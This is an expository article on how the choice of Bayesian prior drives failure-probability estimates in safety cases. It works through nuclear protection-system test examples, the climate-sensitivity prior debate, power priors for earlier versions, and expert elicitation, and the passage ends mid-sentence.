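# Priors and sensitivity analysis in Bayesian safety cases

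## What a safety case claims and where a Bayesian estimate enters it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms write safety cases, and researchers have recently adapted the method to artificial intelligence. Some of the claims are numerical, such as the probability that a reactor's shutdown system fails when needed. An assessor can support such a claim with a Bayesian estimate. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure probabilities, and updates it with test results. Safety-critical systems that are ready for use have usually shown few or no failures in testing, so the estimate can depend heavily on the prior.

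*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulation changed at the same time, so that the regulator set goals and the operator had to show how its design met them. Other industries followed after their own disasters, including the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion of 1988 and the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The paper also concedes that robust evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases is lacking, and that a careless organisation can turn them into paperwork. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has a similar worry. Its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced new guidance to help operators return to documents they actually use, rather than ones produced mainly to satisfy the regulatory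 process.

### Claim, argument, evidence

ONR's new guidance, *Safety cases*, distinguishes three parts of a safety case. A claim is an assertion that the writer must show to be true with appropriate confidence, for instance that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products. The evidence consists of facts from test results, engineering calculations and operating experience. The argument is the reasoning, including its assumptions, that connects the evidence to the claim. The organisation responsible for the site writes and owns the case, and ONR's inspectors assess it.

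At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, for example, the primary protection system, which had to act if the reactor entered a dangerous condition, ran on computers. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a parliamentary answer of 1991, the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software being used until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. Part of the evidence was to come from running the equipment. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a programme of tests on a representative set of the hardware, using a purpose-built test harness. More recently, ONR (2024) gave testing a significant role in the safety justification for the software-based protection system of Hinkley Point C, a station under construction.

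*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches the same structure for a highly capable general-purpose AI model. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or a regulator decides. In an illustrative example, the claim is that the model's probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below 1 in 10 million per year. The argument is that even if the model tried to cause serious harm, it would lack the abilities to do so. The evidence includes capability tests, expert consultation and a report from outside testers who probed the model for dangerous behaviour. Buhl and colleagues do not vouch for the soundness of this example.

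The argument is the easiest of the three parts to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to an AI safety case template that places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

In a safety case, a Bayesian estimate is part of the argument that links the evidence to the claim. Suppose the claim is that a protection system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and the evidence is a log of tests without a failure. Getting from that log to a level of confidence in the claim requires a statistical model, and the prior is one of the model's assumptions. A reviewer can therefore accept every test result and still reject the conclusion because they disagree with the prior or another assumption.

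The number is usually only part of the case. In *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the regulator ONR wants the case for software to rest mainly on the quality of its production and on independent checks of the finished product. Statistical testing is "highly recommended" as numerical support.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The failure probability p is the unknown chance that the system fails on one demand. A Bayesian assessor expresses uncertainty about p as a distribution over the values from 0 to 1. The prior is that distribution before the assessor sees the test data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed test results for each possible value of p. The posterior is the distribution the assessor gets by combining the two. Posterior confidence in a claim is the posterior probability that p lies below the claimed bound.

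Bayes' rule does the combining:

posterior(p) = prior(p) × likelihood(p) ÷ C

Here C is the total of prior × likelihood over all values of p, and dividing by C makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. The posterior gives more weight than the prior did to values of p that make the observed results comparatively probable.

If the system fails k times in n independent tests, the likelihood is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. This formula holds only under conditions that EDF Energy (2024), which operates Britain's nuclear power stations, sets for its own statistical testing. Engineers must draw the tests at random from a model of the demands the system will meet in service. No test may influence another, and a checker must catch every failure. ONR adds that the system must start every test in the same state.

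The prior is usually a Beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Its density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Multiplying this by the likelihood adds the exponents and gives pᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹. A Beta(a, b) prior with k failures in n tests therefore becomes a Beta(a + k, b + n − k) posterior.

Each failure adds one to a and each success adds one to b, so after k failures in n tests the mean moves from a/(a + b) to (a + k)/(a + b + n). One can loosely read a and b as the numbers of failures and successes that the assessor credits to the system before the first test. The Beta family is a mathematical convenience, and an engineer's beliefs about a reactor need not fit it.

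### A thousand clean tests

Consider a protection system that completes 1,000 independent tests without a failure. Its owner claims that p is at most 0.001, and the regulator requires 95% posterior confidence. These figures are realistic for nuclear software. ONR treats 1 in 1,000 as the limit for a computer-based system in the middle of its three safety classes, and considers an estimate conservative at a confidence level of 95 to 99%.

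Take the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), under which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. With k = 0 and n = 1,000 the posterior is Beta(1, 1001). For a Beta(1, b) distribution, the probability that p is at most x equals 1 − (1 − x)ᵇ, so

P(p ≤ 0.001) = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰¹ ≈ 0.63.

The posterior confidence is 63%, and the claim fails. The tests raised confidence in the claim from 0.1% under the same prior. If the system continued without a failure, posterior confidence would reach 95% after 2,994 tests in total.

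The mean of this posterior is 1/1,002, so an assessor with a uniform prior would put the chance of failure on the next demand just under the bound of 0.001, but would be only 63% sure that p itself is under it. Reporting the mean when the regulator asked for confidence makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The uniform prior assigns a probability of one half to the system failing more often than it works, so it is not neutral. Hardly any engineer believes a finished protection system is that likely to be so unreliable, and other priors give very different answers for the same 1,000 tests.

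### Two meanings of 95%

Classical statistics uses no prior. The statistician calculates how improbable the clean record would be if the system were too unreliable. If p were exactly 0.001, the system would pass n tests in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ, and if p were larger, the probability would be lower. At n = 2,995 that probability drops below 5%, so after about 3,000 clean tests the statistician can state with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.001. The same formula reproduces the figures that ONR gives its inspectors for a bound of 1 in 10,000: about 46,000 clean tests at 99% confidence and about 7,000 at 50%.

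With a uniform prior, the numbers of tests the two methods require differ by only one, but their percentages mean different things. The classical 95% describes the test procedure, which would pass at most 5% of the systems that violate the bound. If a manufacturer's systems all have a p slightly above 0.001, about one in twenty will pass the 2,995 tests. The claim that p meets the bound is false for every system that passes, even though the 95% confidence is stated correctly.

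The Bayesian 95% is a probability about the one system under assessment. Given the prior and the test results, there is a 95% chance that its p is at most 0.001. A regulator deciding whether to switch the system on wants to know this probability, but its reliability depends on the prior. An assessor who knew that manufacturer's record would have put almost all the prior probability on values of p above 0.001, and 2,995 tests without a failure would not have been enough to support the claim.

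Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer the Bayesian reading. They find the classical one contrived because it refers to hypothetical experiments. They also note that the two approaches generally agree to within an order of magnitude, unless the Bayesian starts from extremely strong beliefs. This exception is important in safety work because, for the most demanding requirements, an estimate can reach the required figure only if it starts from strong prior beliefs.

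### Why testing alone runs out

Littlewood and Strigini show that if software has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the assessor's prior gave every failure rate equal weight, the probability that it will run for a further t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀ this is one half, so a clean run supports no better than even odds of another clean run of the same length. After the 1,000 clean tests, the uniform prior gives almost the same result, a probability of 1,001/2,001 that the next 1,000 are also clean.

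Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours for some equipment. An assessor without prior knowledge would have to observe 10⁹ hours without a failure to put even the median time to failure at 10⁹ hours. That would take about 114,000 years on one machine, or 114 years on a thousand. The requirement is reasonable because, even at that failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure, according to a calculation cited by Littlewood and Strigini. The system is also likely to be one of many on board.

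The same difficulty applies to systems that act on demand. Showing with 95% classical confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below a small bound x takes roughly 3/x tests without a failure. The table assumes one test a minute, around the clock.

| Claimed bound on p | Clean tests needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 3 weeks |
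| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 57 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | 5,700 years |

The last two rows are actual requirements. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, give 1 in 10 million for the protection system of Sizewell B and 1 in a billion for that of the proposed UK EPR reactor. Looking back on their earlier paper, they accept that fast, cheap computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The test equipment then becomes the weak point. If the checker cannot recognise a certain kind of failure, more tests of the same sort will not reveal it. They also explain that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing somebody will pay for, and they reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit.

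One way to avoid the problem is to rely less on the software. ONR regards 1 in 10,000 as the lowest failure probability anyone can justify claiming for a single computer-based safety system, so a plant that needs a lower one has to add a second system of a different kind. Sizewell B, for example, had a secondary protection system that did not rely on computers.

The other way is to use what the assessors already know. By the time a protection system reaches its first statistical test, they know who built it, by what methods, and how similar products have performed. A calculation that starts from ignorance leaves this knowledge out, and years of testing are then needed to make up for it. Assessors can include the knowledge through an informative prior, which favours some values of p strongly enough to change the conclusion.

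An example from Littlewood and Strigini shows how much such a prior may have to contribute. The software is required to have a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours, and it has run for 1,000 hours without failing. Under one prior that lets the software meet the requirement after this test, it already had a 45.8% chance of surviving 10⁶ hours before the test, and the test raised that chance to 50%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that an observer must believe in the 10⁶-hour system from the start.

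That is slightly too strong, because their own formula also allows priors under which passing the test raises confidence more. An observer could begin with even odds that the software fails within the first 1,000 hours and a one-in-four chance that it lasts beyond 10⁶ hours. Passing the test then doubles that chance to one in two. But the initial one-in-four chance must be justified by evidence other than the 1,000-hour test.

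## How the prior drives the estimate when no failures have been seen

Whether a prior is informative enough to change the conclusion depends on the data. Beta(2, 18), for example, has a mean of 1 in 10. If a system fails 100 times in 1,000 tests, this prior gives an estimate of 10.0% for the failure probability p, and the uniform prior gives nearly the same estimate, 10.1%. But if the system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the uniform prior gives 95% confidence that p is at most 0.001, while Beta(2, 18) gives only 80%. A regulator who requires 95% confidence in that bound would accept the system under the uniform prior and reject it under Beta(2, 18).

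Statisticians often describe the strength of a prior by its effective sample size, the number of tests that would carry the same weight. A Beta(1, b) prior acts like roughly b tests without a failure, because its density is proportional to (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, which is also the likelihood of b − 1 such tests. An assessor who adopts Beta(1, 2000) therefore holds the same beliefs as one who started from the uniform prior and then saw 1,999 tests without a failure.

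### Four priors, one test log

The protection system from the running example has passed 1,000 independent tests, and its owner claims that p is at most 0.001. A Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a, b + 1000) posterior. When a is 1, the formula from the uniform case still applies, so Beta(1, 2000) gives

P(p ≤ 0.001) = 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

When a is 2, the formula has one more term. For a Beta(2, m) distribution, the probability that p is at most x equals 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ⁺¹ − (m + 1)x(1 − x)ᵐ. Beta(2, 18) leads to m = 1,018, and so to

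P(p ≤ 0.001) = 1 − 0.999¹⁰¹⁹ − 1.019 × 0.999¹⁰¹⁸ ≈ 1 − 0.361 − 0.368 ≈ 0.27.

The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), comes from a general rule for constructing priors. The answer under this prior has no equally short formula, but for small p it is very close to 0.84, the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies within √2 standard deviations of its mean.

| Prior | Confidence before testing | Confidence after 1,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 95% |
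|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 18) | 0.02% | 27% | about 4,700 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.1% | 63% | 2,994 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 2% | 84% | about 1,920 |
| Beta(1, 2000) | 86% | 95% | 995 |

Only the Beta(1, 2000) prior meets the regulator's requirement, with five tests to spare. Two thirds of the clean tests behind that 95% are imaginary ones that come from the prior, and the owner would have to justify them with other evidence, such as the record of comparable systems.

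Beta(2, 18) has a more surprising effect. It is equivalent to a uniform prior updated on 18 imaginary tests, one of which failed. Although these are few beside the 1,000 real tests, they cut the posterior confidence from 63% to 27%. The imaginary failure causes this drop. With the 17 imaginary successes alone, the confidence would be 64%, and with the failure alone it would be 26%.

The prior drives the estimate because of its shape near zero, where the density of a Beta(a, b) distribution behaves like pᵃ⁻¹. As p approaches zero, the density falls to zero with a = 2, levels off with a = 1, and grows without limit with a = 0.5. After a thousand tests without a failure, almost all the posterior probability lies in this region, so changing a by one affects the estimate more than changing b by a much larger amount. An effective sample size of a + b doesn't distinguish between the two parameters,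 so a reviewer told that a prior is "worth only 20 tests" should ask how many of those tests count as failures.

### Why the data do not overwhelm the prior

Enough data will often overwhelm any reasonable prior. In *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, Annan and Hargreaves (2020) give the example of a researcher who expects a quantity to be about 100, with a standard deviation of 20. A precise instrument then reads 74.6, with an error of 0.25. The posterior is centred on 74.6 with a standard deviation of 0.25, almost exactly as if there had been no prior, because the prior is nearly flat across the narrow range where the likelihood is concentrated.

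They also describe the opposite case, in which someone times a stone that a colleague drops from head height. The stopwatch has a standard error of 0.25 seconds and reads 0.60 seconds. Anyone who treats this reading as a probability distribution for the true time must conclude that the colleague has a 16% chance of being under 60 cm tall and a 16% chance of being over 4.5 metres. With a prior based on the heights of British men, the measurement is so crude that the posterior matches the prior to two decimal places.

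A clean test log resembles the precise instrument for large values of p and the stopwatch for small ones. The likelihood of 1,000 clean tests is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰:

| Failure probability p | Chance of 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% |

Relative to a failure probability of 1 in a million, the tests make 1 in 100 about 23,000 times less credible, but 1 in 10,000 only 1.1 times less credible. Among the values that satisfy the owner's claim, the likelihood varies by a factor of less than three, so the assessor's view of their relative plausibility will be much the same after the tests as before. The posterior confidence in the claim then depends on how much belief the prior placed on those values, compared with the values just above the bound.

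Data overwhelm the prior once the system fails reasonably often, because failures move the peak of the likelihood away from zero. Even then, a strong prior can keep affecting the estimate for a while. After 100 failures in 1,000 tests, a Beta(1, 2000) prior gives an estimate of 3.4%, well below the observed 10% but high enough that nobody using that prior would still believe the owner's claim.

Clean tests can also bring the priors into agreement if there are many more of them than the bound requires. After 10,000 clean tests, all four priors give more than 99.9% confidence that p is at most 1 in 1,000. But if the regulator then asks about 1 in 10,000, the priors disagree again, giving 26% confidence for Beta(2, 18), 63% for the uniform prior, 84% for the Jeffreys prior and 70% for Beta(1, 2000). The prior strongly affects the answer when the number of tests multiplied by the bound is around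 one or lower, whether the tests are demands on a reactor or miles driven by an autonomous vehicle. For the strictest requirements in aviation and nuclear power, that product is usually far below one.

### No prior is neutral

The uniform prior favours high failure probabilities, so it does not suit an assessor who wants a neutral prior. The bias is clearest in powers of ten, the scale on which engineers tend to think about reliability. The prior puts 90% of its weight on failure probabilities above 1 in 10 and only 0.9% between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

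A log-uniform prior gives every power of ten the same weight. Its density is proportional to 1/p. Because the total weight of 1/p is infinite if p can go all the way to zero, the assessor has to choose a smallest possible value, ε. After 1,000 clean tests the posterior is proportional to (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰/p. The area under this curve above 0.001 is 0.22, whatever the cut-off. The total area is 6.33 if ε is one in a million and 1.82 if ε is 1 in 10,000, so

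confidence with ε = 1 in a million: 1 − 0.22/6.33 ≈ 97%

confidence with ε = 1 in 10,000: 1 − 0.22/1.82 ≈ 88%.

The system passes with the lower cut-off and fails with the higher one. At 1 in 100,000 it narrowly fails, with just under 95% confidence. An assessor can bring the confidence arbitrarily close to 100% by moving ε closer to zero, without running another test. The tests provide almost no basis for choosing ε, because values this small would all lead to nearly the same test results.

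Even uniform priors can contradict each other, because the result depends on which quantity is given the uniform distribution. Suppose an assessor claims to know nothing about the chance that the system will get through its next 3,000 demands without failing, and gives every value of that chance equal weight. This is equivalent to a Beta(1, 3000) prior on p, which gives 95% confidence that p is at most 0.001 before any testing. If the assessor had instead given every value of p equal weight, that confidence would have been 0.1%.

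The Jeffreys prior avoids this contradiction. It is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the planned tests are expected to estimate the parameter. For pass-or-fail tests, the Fisher information is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which gives a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior for p. An assessor reaches the same beliefs whether they apply the rule to p, log p or the chance of surviving 3,000 demands.

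However, the prior this rule gives depends on the test plan. It is Beta(0.5, 0.5) if the number of tests is fixed in advance. If the engineers had planned to continue until the first failure, the Fisher information would be different and the prior density would be proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)), which behaves like the log-uniform prior near zero. It seems odd for beliefs about a reactor's protection system to depend on when the engineers planned to stop testing it.

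### Default priors and personal priors

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether to use formal rules for choosing priors. In *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (2006), James Berger urged them to trust priors that come from such rules and to be more careful with flat or vague priors that analysts adopt casually. A mandatory rule appeals to regulators because it stops both the operator and the inspector from tilting the prior towards the answer they want. It also spares experts from pretending they can state a whole distribution, which is very hard to do.

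Michael Goldstein argued in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis* (2006) that the subjectivist approach is the only feasible one for many important practical problems. On this view, a prior must state what some person believes, but a default prior may not describe anyone's beliefs. The Jeffreys and uniform priors both give a 50% probability that a protection system fails on more than half of all demands. If nobody believes this, it is unclear why a regulator should act on a percentage calculated from either prior.

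The statistician Andrew Gelman shows that a flat prior is not cautious either. In one survey, 56% of the most attractive parents' children were girls, compared with 48% of other parents' children. After a correction for multiple comparisons, a difference this large would arise by chance a fifth of the time. With a uniform prior, the data still imply a 90% probability that attractive parents have more daughters. Other known influences on the sex ratio, such as the mother's age, shift it by less than half a percentage point. With a prior that reflects this, the probability drops to about 60%.

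Gelman's *What's wrong with Bayes* gives a simple example of a prior driving an estimate. With a flat prior, an estimate one standard error above zero gives an 84% probability that the true effect is positive, or odds of about 5 to 1, from data he calls indistinguishable from noise. One reader objected that those odds are fair under any prior that is roughly flat around the estimate. That is correct, but the odds are only justified in practice if large effects are as common as such a prior implies, and Gelman argues that in most research they are not. The flat prior produces too much confidence in his examples, but probably too little for a protection system, because it puts most of its weight on implausibly high failure probabilities.

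Annan and Hargreaves criticize the Jeffreys prior for a different reason, calling it a "see no evil" approach because it gives no probability to events about which the observations are uninformative. This is a serious objection if those events are dangerous. When tests have found no failures, though, the values they cannot distinguish are very low failure probabilities, and the Jeffreys prior puts only 0.2% of its weight below 1 in 100,000. Neglecting the possibility that the system is extremely reliable makes the assessment err on the safe side.

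A better reason for caution is that the Jeffreys prior is lenient when there are no failures. It gives a 95% probability that p is below 0.001 after about 1,920 clean tests, but a system with p just above 0.001 has a 15% chance of passing that many. The classical rule requires 2,995 tests, which lowers the chance to 5%. Defenders of the prior like it partly because its intervals are usually close to classical confidence intervals, but here the two differ.

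### The dispute over climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have argued about these questions for two decades. Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Observations rule out very low values fairly well, but individual records have done much less to exclude very high ones. The prior therefore strongly influences the estimated risk of extreme warming.

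Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, showed that any probabilistic estimate of climate sensitivity depends critically on prior assumptions. With a uniform prior, the upper end of their 5–95% range was 11.6 degrees. They proposed choosing the prior according to the purpose of the forecast. For forecasts of warming this century, this gave a range of 1.4 to 4.1 degrees.

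The climate scientist James Annan welcomed the demonstration but rejected the remedy, which he took to be a prior that is uniform in whichever variable the forecaster wants to estimate. His blog post *comment on frame et al* (2006) shows that this leads to a contradiction. Suppose someone measures a positive quantity X as 2, with an error of 0.5. A prior uniform in X gives a 2.3% probability that X exceeds 3, while a prior uniform in X⁴ gives a 7.8% probability that X⁴ exceeds 81. Since X⁴ exceeds 81 exactly when X exceeds 3, the two probabilities should be equal.

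Annan also separated two questions: what a study would tell somebody who knew nothing else about climate sensitivity, and how large that sensitivity is, given everything scientists know. A uniform prior is at best an attempt to answer the first, and he thought that users of climate forecasts want an answer to the second. A regulator deciding whether a reactor may start likewise wants an estimate that uses everything known about the reactor.

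Others used the uniform prior too. According to Climate Audit's *Pitfalls in climate sensitivity estimation* (2015), a post on a blog critical of mainstream climate science, the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) stated that all its probability distributions for climate sensitivity were based on one. The post adds that the statement was wrong in two cases.

In the comments under Annan's *Yet more on uniform priors and the misinterpretation of p-values* (2013), the main dispute was how much prior weight to put above 6 degrees. A uniform prior from 0 to 20 degrees puts 70% there, which Annan called ridiculous. His preferred prior, a long-tailed Cauchy distribution, put 18% there, and he thought even that rather high.

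Nicholas Lewis, who favours objective priors, replied that a noninformative prior has no direct interpretation as a probability and is instead a weighting that reflects how much the data can reveal at each value of the parameter. He conceded the 70% for the uniform distribution as such, and he agreed that this prior had exaggerated the risk of high sensitivity. He explained that the data are much less informative about high values than about low ones, so a noninformative prior has to decline as the sensitivity rises. Annan answered that Bayes' theorem requires the prior to be a probability distribution, whatever it is called. Annan has the stronger position, at least where somebody will act on the result, because a prior that is only a weighting needs a further argument to show why the posterior is a probability that a decision-maker can use. Both men nonetheless rejected the uniform prior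 in practice.

The choice of prior changed the tail considerably. Most estimates at the time put the probability that climate sensitivity exceeds 6 degrees above 5%. Annan and his colleague Julia Hargreaves recalculated with priors they considered reasonable and found an upper 95% limit close to 4 degrees, which also changed the projected economic losses considerably. In *uniform prior dead at last* (2009), written after a journal accepted this work following several rejections, Annan admitted that there is no simple way to choose a prior. He found even his own Cauchy prior hard to recommend, because under some economic assumptions its long tail makes the expected loss from any extra carbon dioxide infinite.

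The climate scientist Judith Curry argued in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011) that climate models are too inadequate, and scientists too ignorant, to justify any Bayesian probability for the sensitivity. She preferred methods that report a lower and an upper limit for a probability, which leave room for ignorance. Annan and Hargreaves had themselves conceded that no prior represents complete ignorance. Her objection would also apply to many safety cases, but a regulator given only a wide interval would still have to decide what to do with it.

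Estimates of climate sensitivity were also disputed for reasons other than the prior. Henriksson, Arjas and colleagues (2010), in *Comment on "Using multiple observationally-based constraints to estimate climate sensitivity"*, criticised an earlier estimate by Annan and Hargreaves for treating probability densities and likelihoods as interchangeable and for assuming that its sources of evidence were independent. Frame, Booth and colleagues (2014) published a correction nine years after their original paper, because Lewis had pointed out that they had calculated their likelihoods wrongly. The debate had concentrated on the prior, but correcting the likelihoods raised the upper limit under the uniform prior by almost three degrees, from 11.6 to 14.5. Their central conclusion about the influence of priors still stands, as they maintained.

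Later work reduced the influence of the prior by adding different kinds of evidence. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, combined the physics of climate feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century and evidence from ancient climates. They found a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 degrees, which stayed between 2.3 and 4.5 degrees when they varied their assumptions. The evidence from ancient climates was most useful for limiting the upper end, where the other evidence was weaker.

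In *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, Marvel and Webb (2024), two members of that team, note that almost all assessments did not make clear how they dealt with disagreements among experts. They recommend that future assessments ask experts for their priors and state them openly, so that readers can see what each expert believed before the evidence came in.

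## What can justify an informative prior

To defend the prior Beta(1, 2000), the owner of the protection system needs evidence that deserves as much weight as about 2,000 failure-free tests. It might come from the record of similar systems or an earlier version, from how engineers designed and checked the system, or from expert judgement. None of this evidence is a test of the system itself, so the owner also has to argue that it is a reliable guide to the failure probability p.

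### Similar systems and pooled records

Suppose an assessor knows how reliable a class of comparable protection systems is: 90% of them fail once in 10,000 demands and 10% fail once in 500. If the new system is a typical member of the class, the confidence that p is at most 0.001 is 90% before any testing. A system of the better kind has a 0.905 chance of passing 1,000 tests, and a system of the worse kind has a 0.135 chance. After the clean tests,

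confidence = (0.9 × 0.905) ÷ (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.135) ≈ 98%.

A second assessor also includes systems from less experienced suppliers, and half the systems in this wider class fail once in 500 demands. The same tests then give 87%, and the regulator rejects the system. It would pass only if the less reliable systems made up at most about 26% of the class.

The test log doesn't show which reference class to use. Systems with the same supplier, hardware and programming methods closely resemble the new one, but there may be only two or three of them. A wider class has more members, but they resemble the new system less. An owner can nearly always find a feature that excludes an embarrassing failure from the class, so a reviewer should ask which systems the owner left out and why.

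The example also assumes, generously, that the failure probabilities of the comparable systems are known. Most protection systems face few real demands, and a short record with no failures is about as likely with a failure probability of 1 in 500 as with 1 in 10,000. Nuclear risk analysts deal with short records by pooling them. For a component such as an emergency diesel generator, they collect failure data from many plants, estimate how much the failure probability varies between plants, and use the resulting distribution as the prior for one plant. They then update that prior with the plant's own record.

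How much confidence similar systems can justify depends heavily on the variation between plants. Suppose 20 similar systems have each handled 500 demands without a failure. An assessor who assumes that they all share one value of p with the new system can count 10,000 failure-free demands and, starting from the uniform prior, is 99.995% confident in the bound before the first test. But if the systems differ, they provide only 20 observations of what the next system will be like. Even if all 20 certainly met the bound, a uniform prior on the share of systems that meet it would give the next one a probability of 21/22, or about 95%, of meeting it. More demands on the same 20 systems would not raise this figure.

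Pooling suits pumps and generators, which wear out in similar ways at different plants. It suits software less well, because a design fault in one program is present in every copy of it but may not be in any other program.

### Earlier versions and the power prior

The system most similar to a new one is usually its own previous version. If that version passed 2,000 tests and the owner counts them all as evidence for the new version, 1,000 tests of the new version without a failure bring the confidence to 95%. But the engineers presumably changed something, and a small change to software can introduce a serious fault.

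The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000, gives old data a reduced weight. The assessor raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

prior(p) ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^a₀ × initial prior(p)

A factor of 0 discards the old data. A factor of 1, as *From priors to performance* (2026) points out, is the same as ordinary Bayesian updating from one data set to the next. The old sample counts as roughly a₀ times its real size, according to *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026). For clean tests and a uniform initial prior this is exact, and the prior is Beta(1, 1 + 2000a₀). After 1,000 clean tests of the new version,

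P(p ≤ 0.001) = 1 − 0.999^(1001 + 2000a₀).

| Factor a₀ | Old tests counted | Posterior confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 63.3% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 86.5% |
| 0.9 | 1,800 | 93.9% |
| 0.997 | 1,994 | 95.0% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 95.0% |

The system passes only if the factor is at least 0.997, so the owner can give up no more than six of the 2,000 old tests, which amounts to treating the two versions as identical. With a factor of 0.5, the owner would need 1,994 clean tests of the new version instead of 1,000. At one test a minute, the extra tests would take less than a day, probably less time than arguing with the regulator about the factor. For a bound of 1 in 10 million, more testing is less practical.

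Statisticians have tried to let the data choose the factor by giving a₀ a prior of its own and updating it along with p, a method called the normalized power prior. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and Held, 2022) states the drawback in its title. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, 2023) proves for a broad class of models that, as the data accumulate, the estimated factor goes to 0 if the old and new data differ at all, but does not go to 1 if they agree completely. In the protection system example, a uniform prior on a₀ leads to an average factor of only 0.61 and a confidence of only 88%, even though both records are spotless.

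Two clean logs can't establish that the old and new versions are equally reliable. If the change had raised p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the new version would still have a 37% chance of passing all its tests. The case for a high factor therefore has to come from an engineering analysis of what changed, even though *The Optimal Discounting Parameter* derives a best factor that equals 1 when the old and new data are fully compatible. An assessor who doesn't trust such an analysis can calculate the worst case for the replacement instead.

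It is also hard to decide how to count old failures. Suppose the earlier version failed once in its 2,000 tests, and the engineers found and removed the fault. After 1,000 clean tests of the new version, the confidence is 80% if the owner counts the old tests in full, including the failure, and 95% if the owner leaves out the failure because the fault is gone. Leaving it out may be reasonable, but it assumes that the repair worked and that whatever produced one fault didn't produce others.

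### Design and verification evidence

Engineers also know how the developers specified, wrote and checked the software, and ONR wants the case for software to rest mainly on this kind of evidence. But there is no accepted way to convert a code review into a distribution over p. Good methods make low values of p more plausible, but engineers have to judge how much more.

A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification can't justify an informative prior by itself. Suppose an assessor gives a 50% chance that the proof rules out failures altogether, and spreads the other 50% uniformly over all values of p. After 1,000 clean tests, confidence in the bound exceeds 99.9%. Most of that confidence comes from the initial 50% chance of no failures, and choosing that number requires a judgment about how likely it is that the specification is wrong or the sensors will fail.

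### Asking experts

The nuclear industry contributed much to the formal methods for collecting such judgements. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, credit the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission with the first attempt to standardise the use of expert judgement, in 1975. That attempt revealed large differences between experts' judgements, which raised the question of how to check and combine them.

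The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) relies on discussion. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, describe its steps:

1. A facilitator trains the experts in probability and gives them a practice problem.
2. The experts declare their interests, their expertise and the evidence they will use.
3. Each expert gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles for the unknown quantity. The order of the questions is meant to reduce anchoring and overconfidence.
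4. The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's answers and shows all of them to the group.
5. The experts discuss their differences and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.
6. The facilitator explains what the agreed distribution implies, and the experts revise it if they disagree with the implications.

*Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) adds that the experts should first answer individually, without knowing what the others believe, and that the session should end with a written record. A safety case reviewer will want to see that record.

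Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, uses a formula instead of a consensus. The experts answer calibration questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows or will soon learn the answers, as well as the questions of interest. For each quantity they usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If the shares the analyst finds over N questions are s₁ to s₄, and the expected shares are q₁ to q₄, the mismatch is

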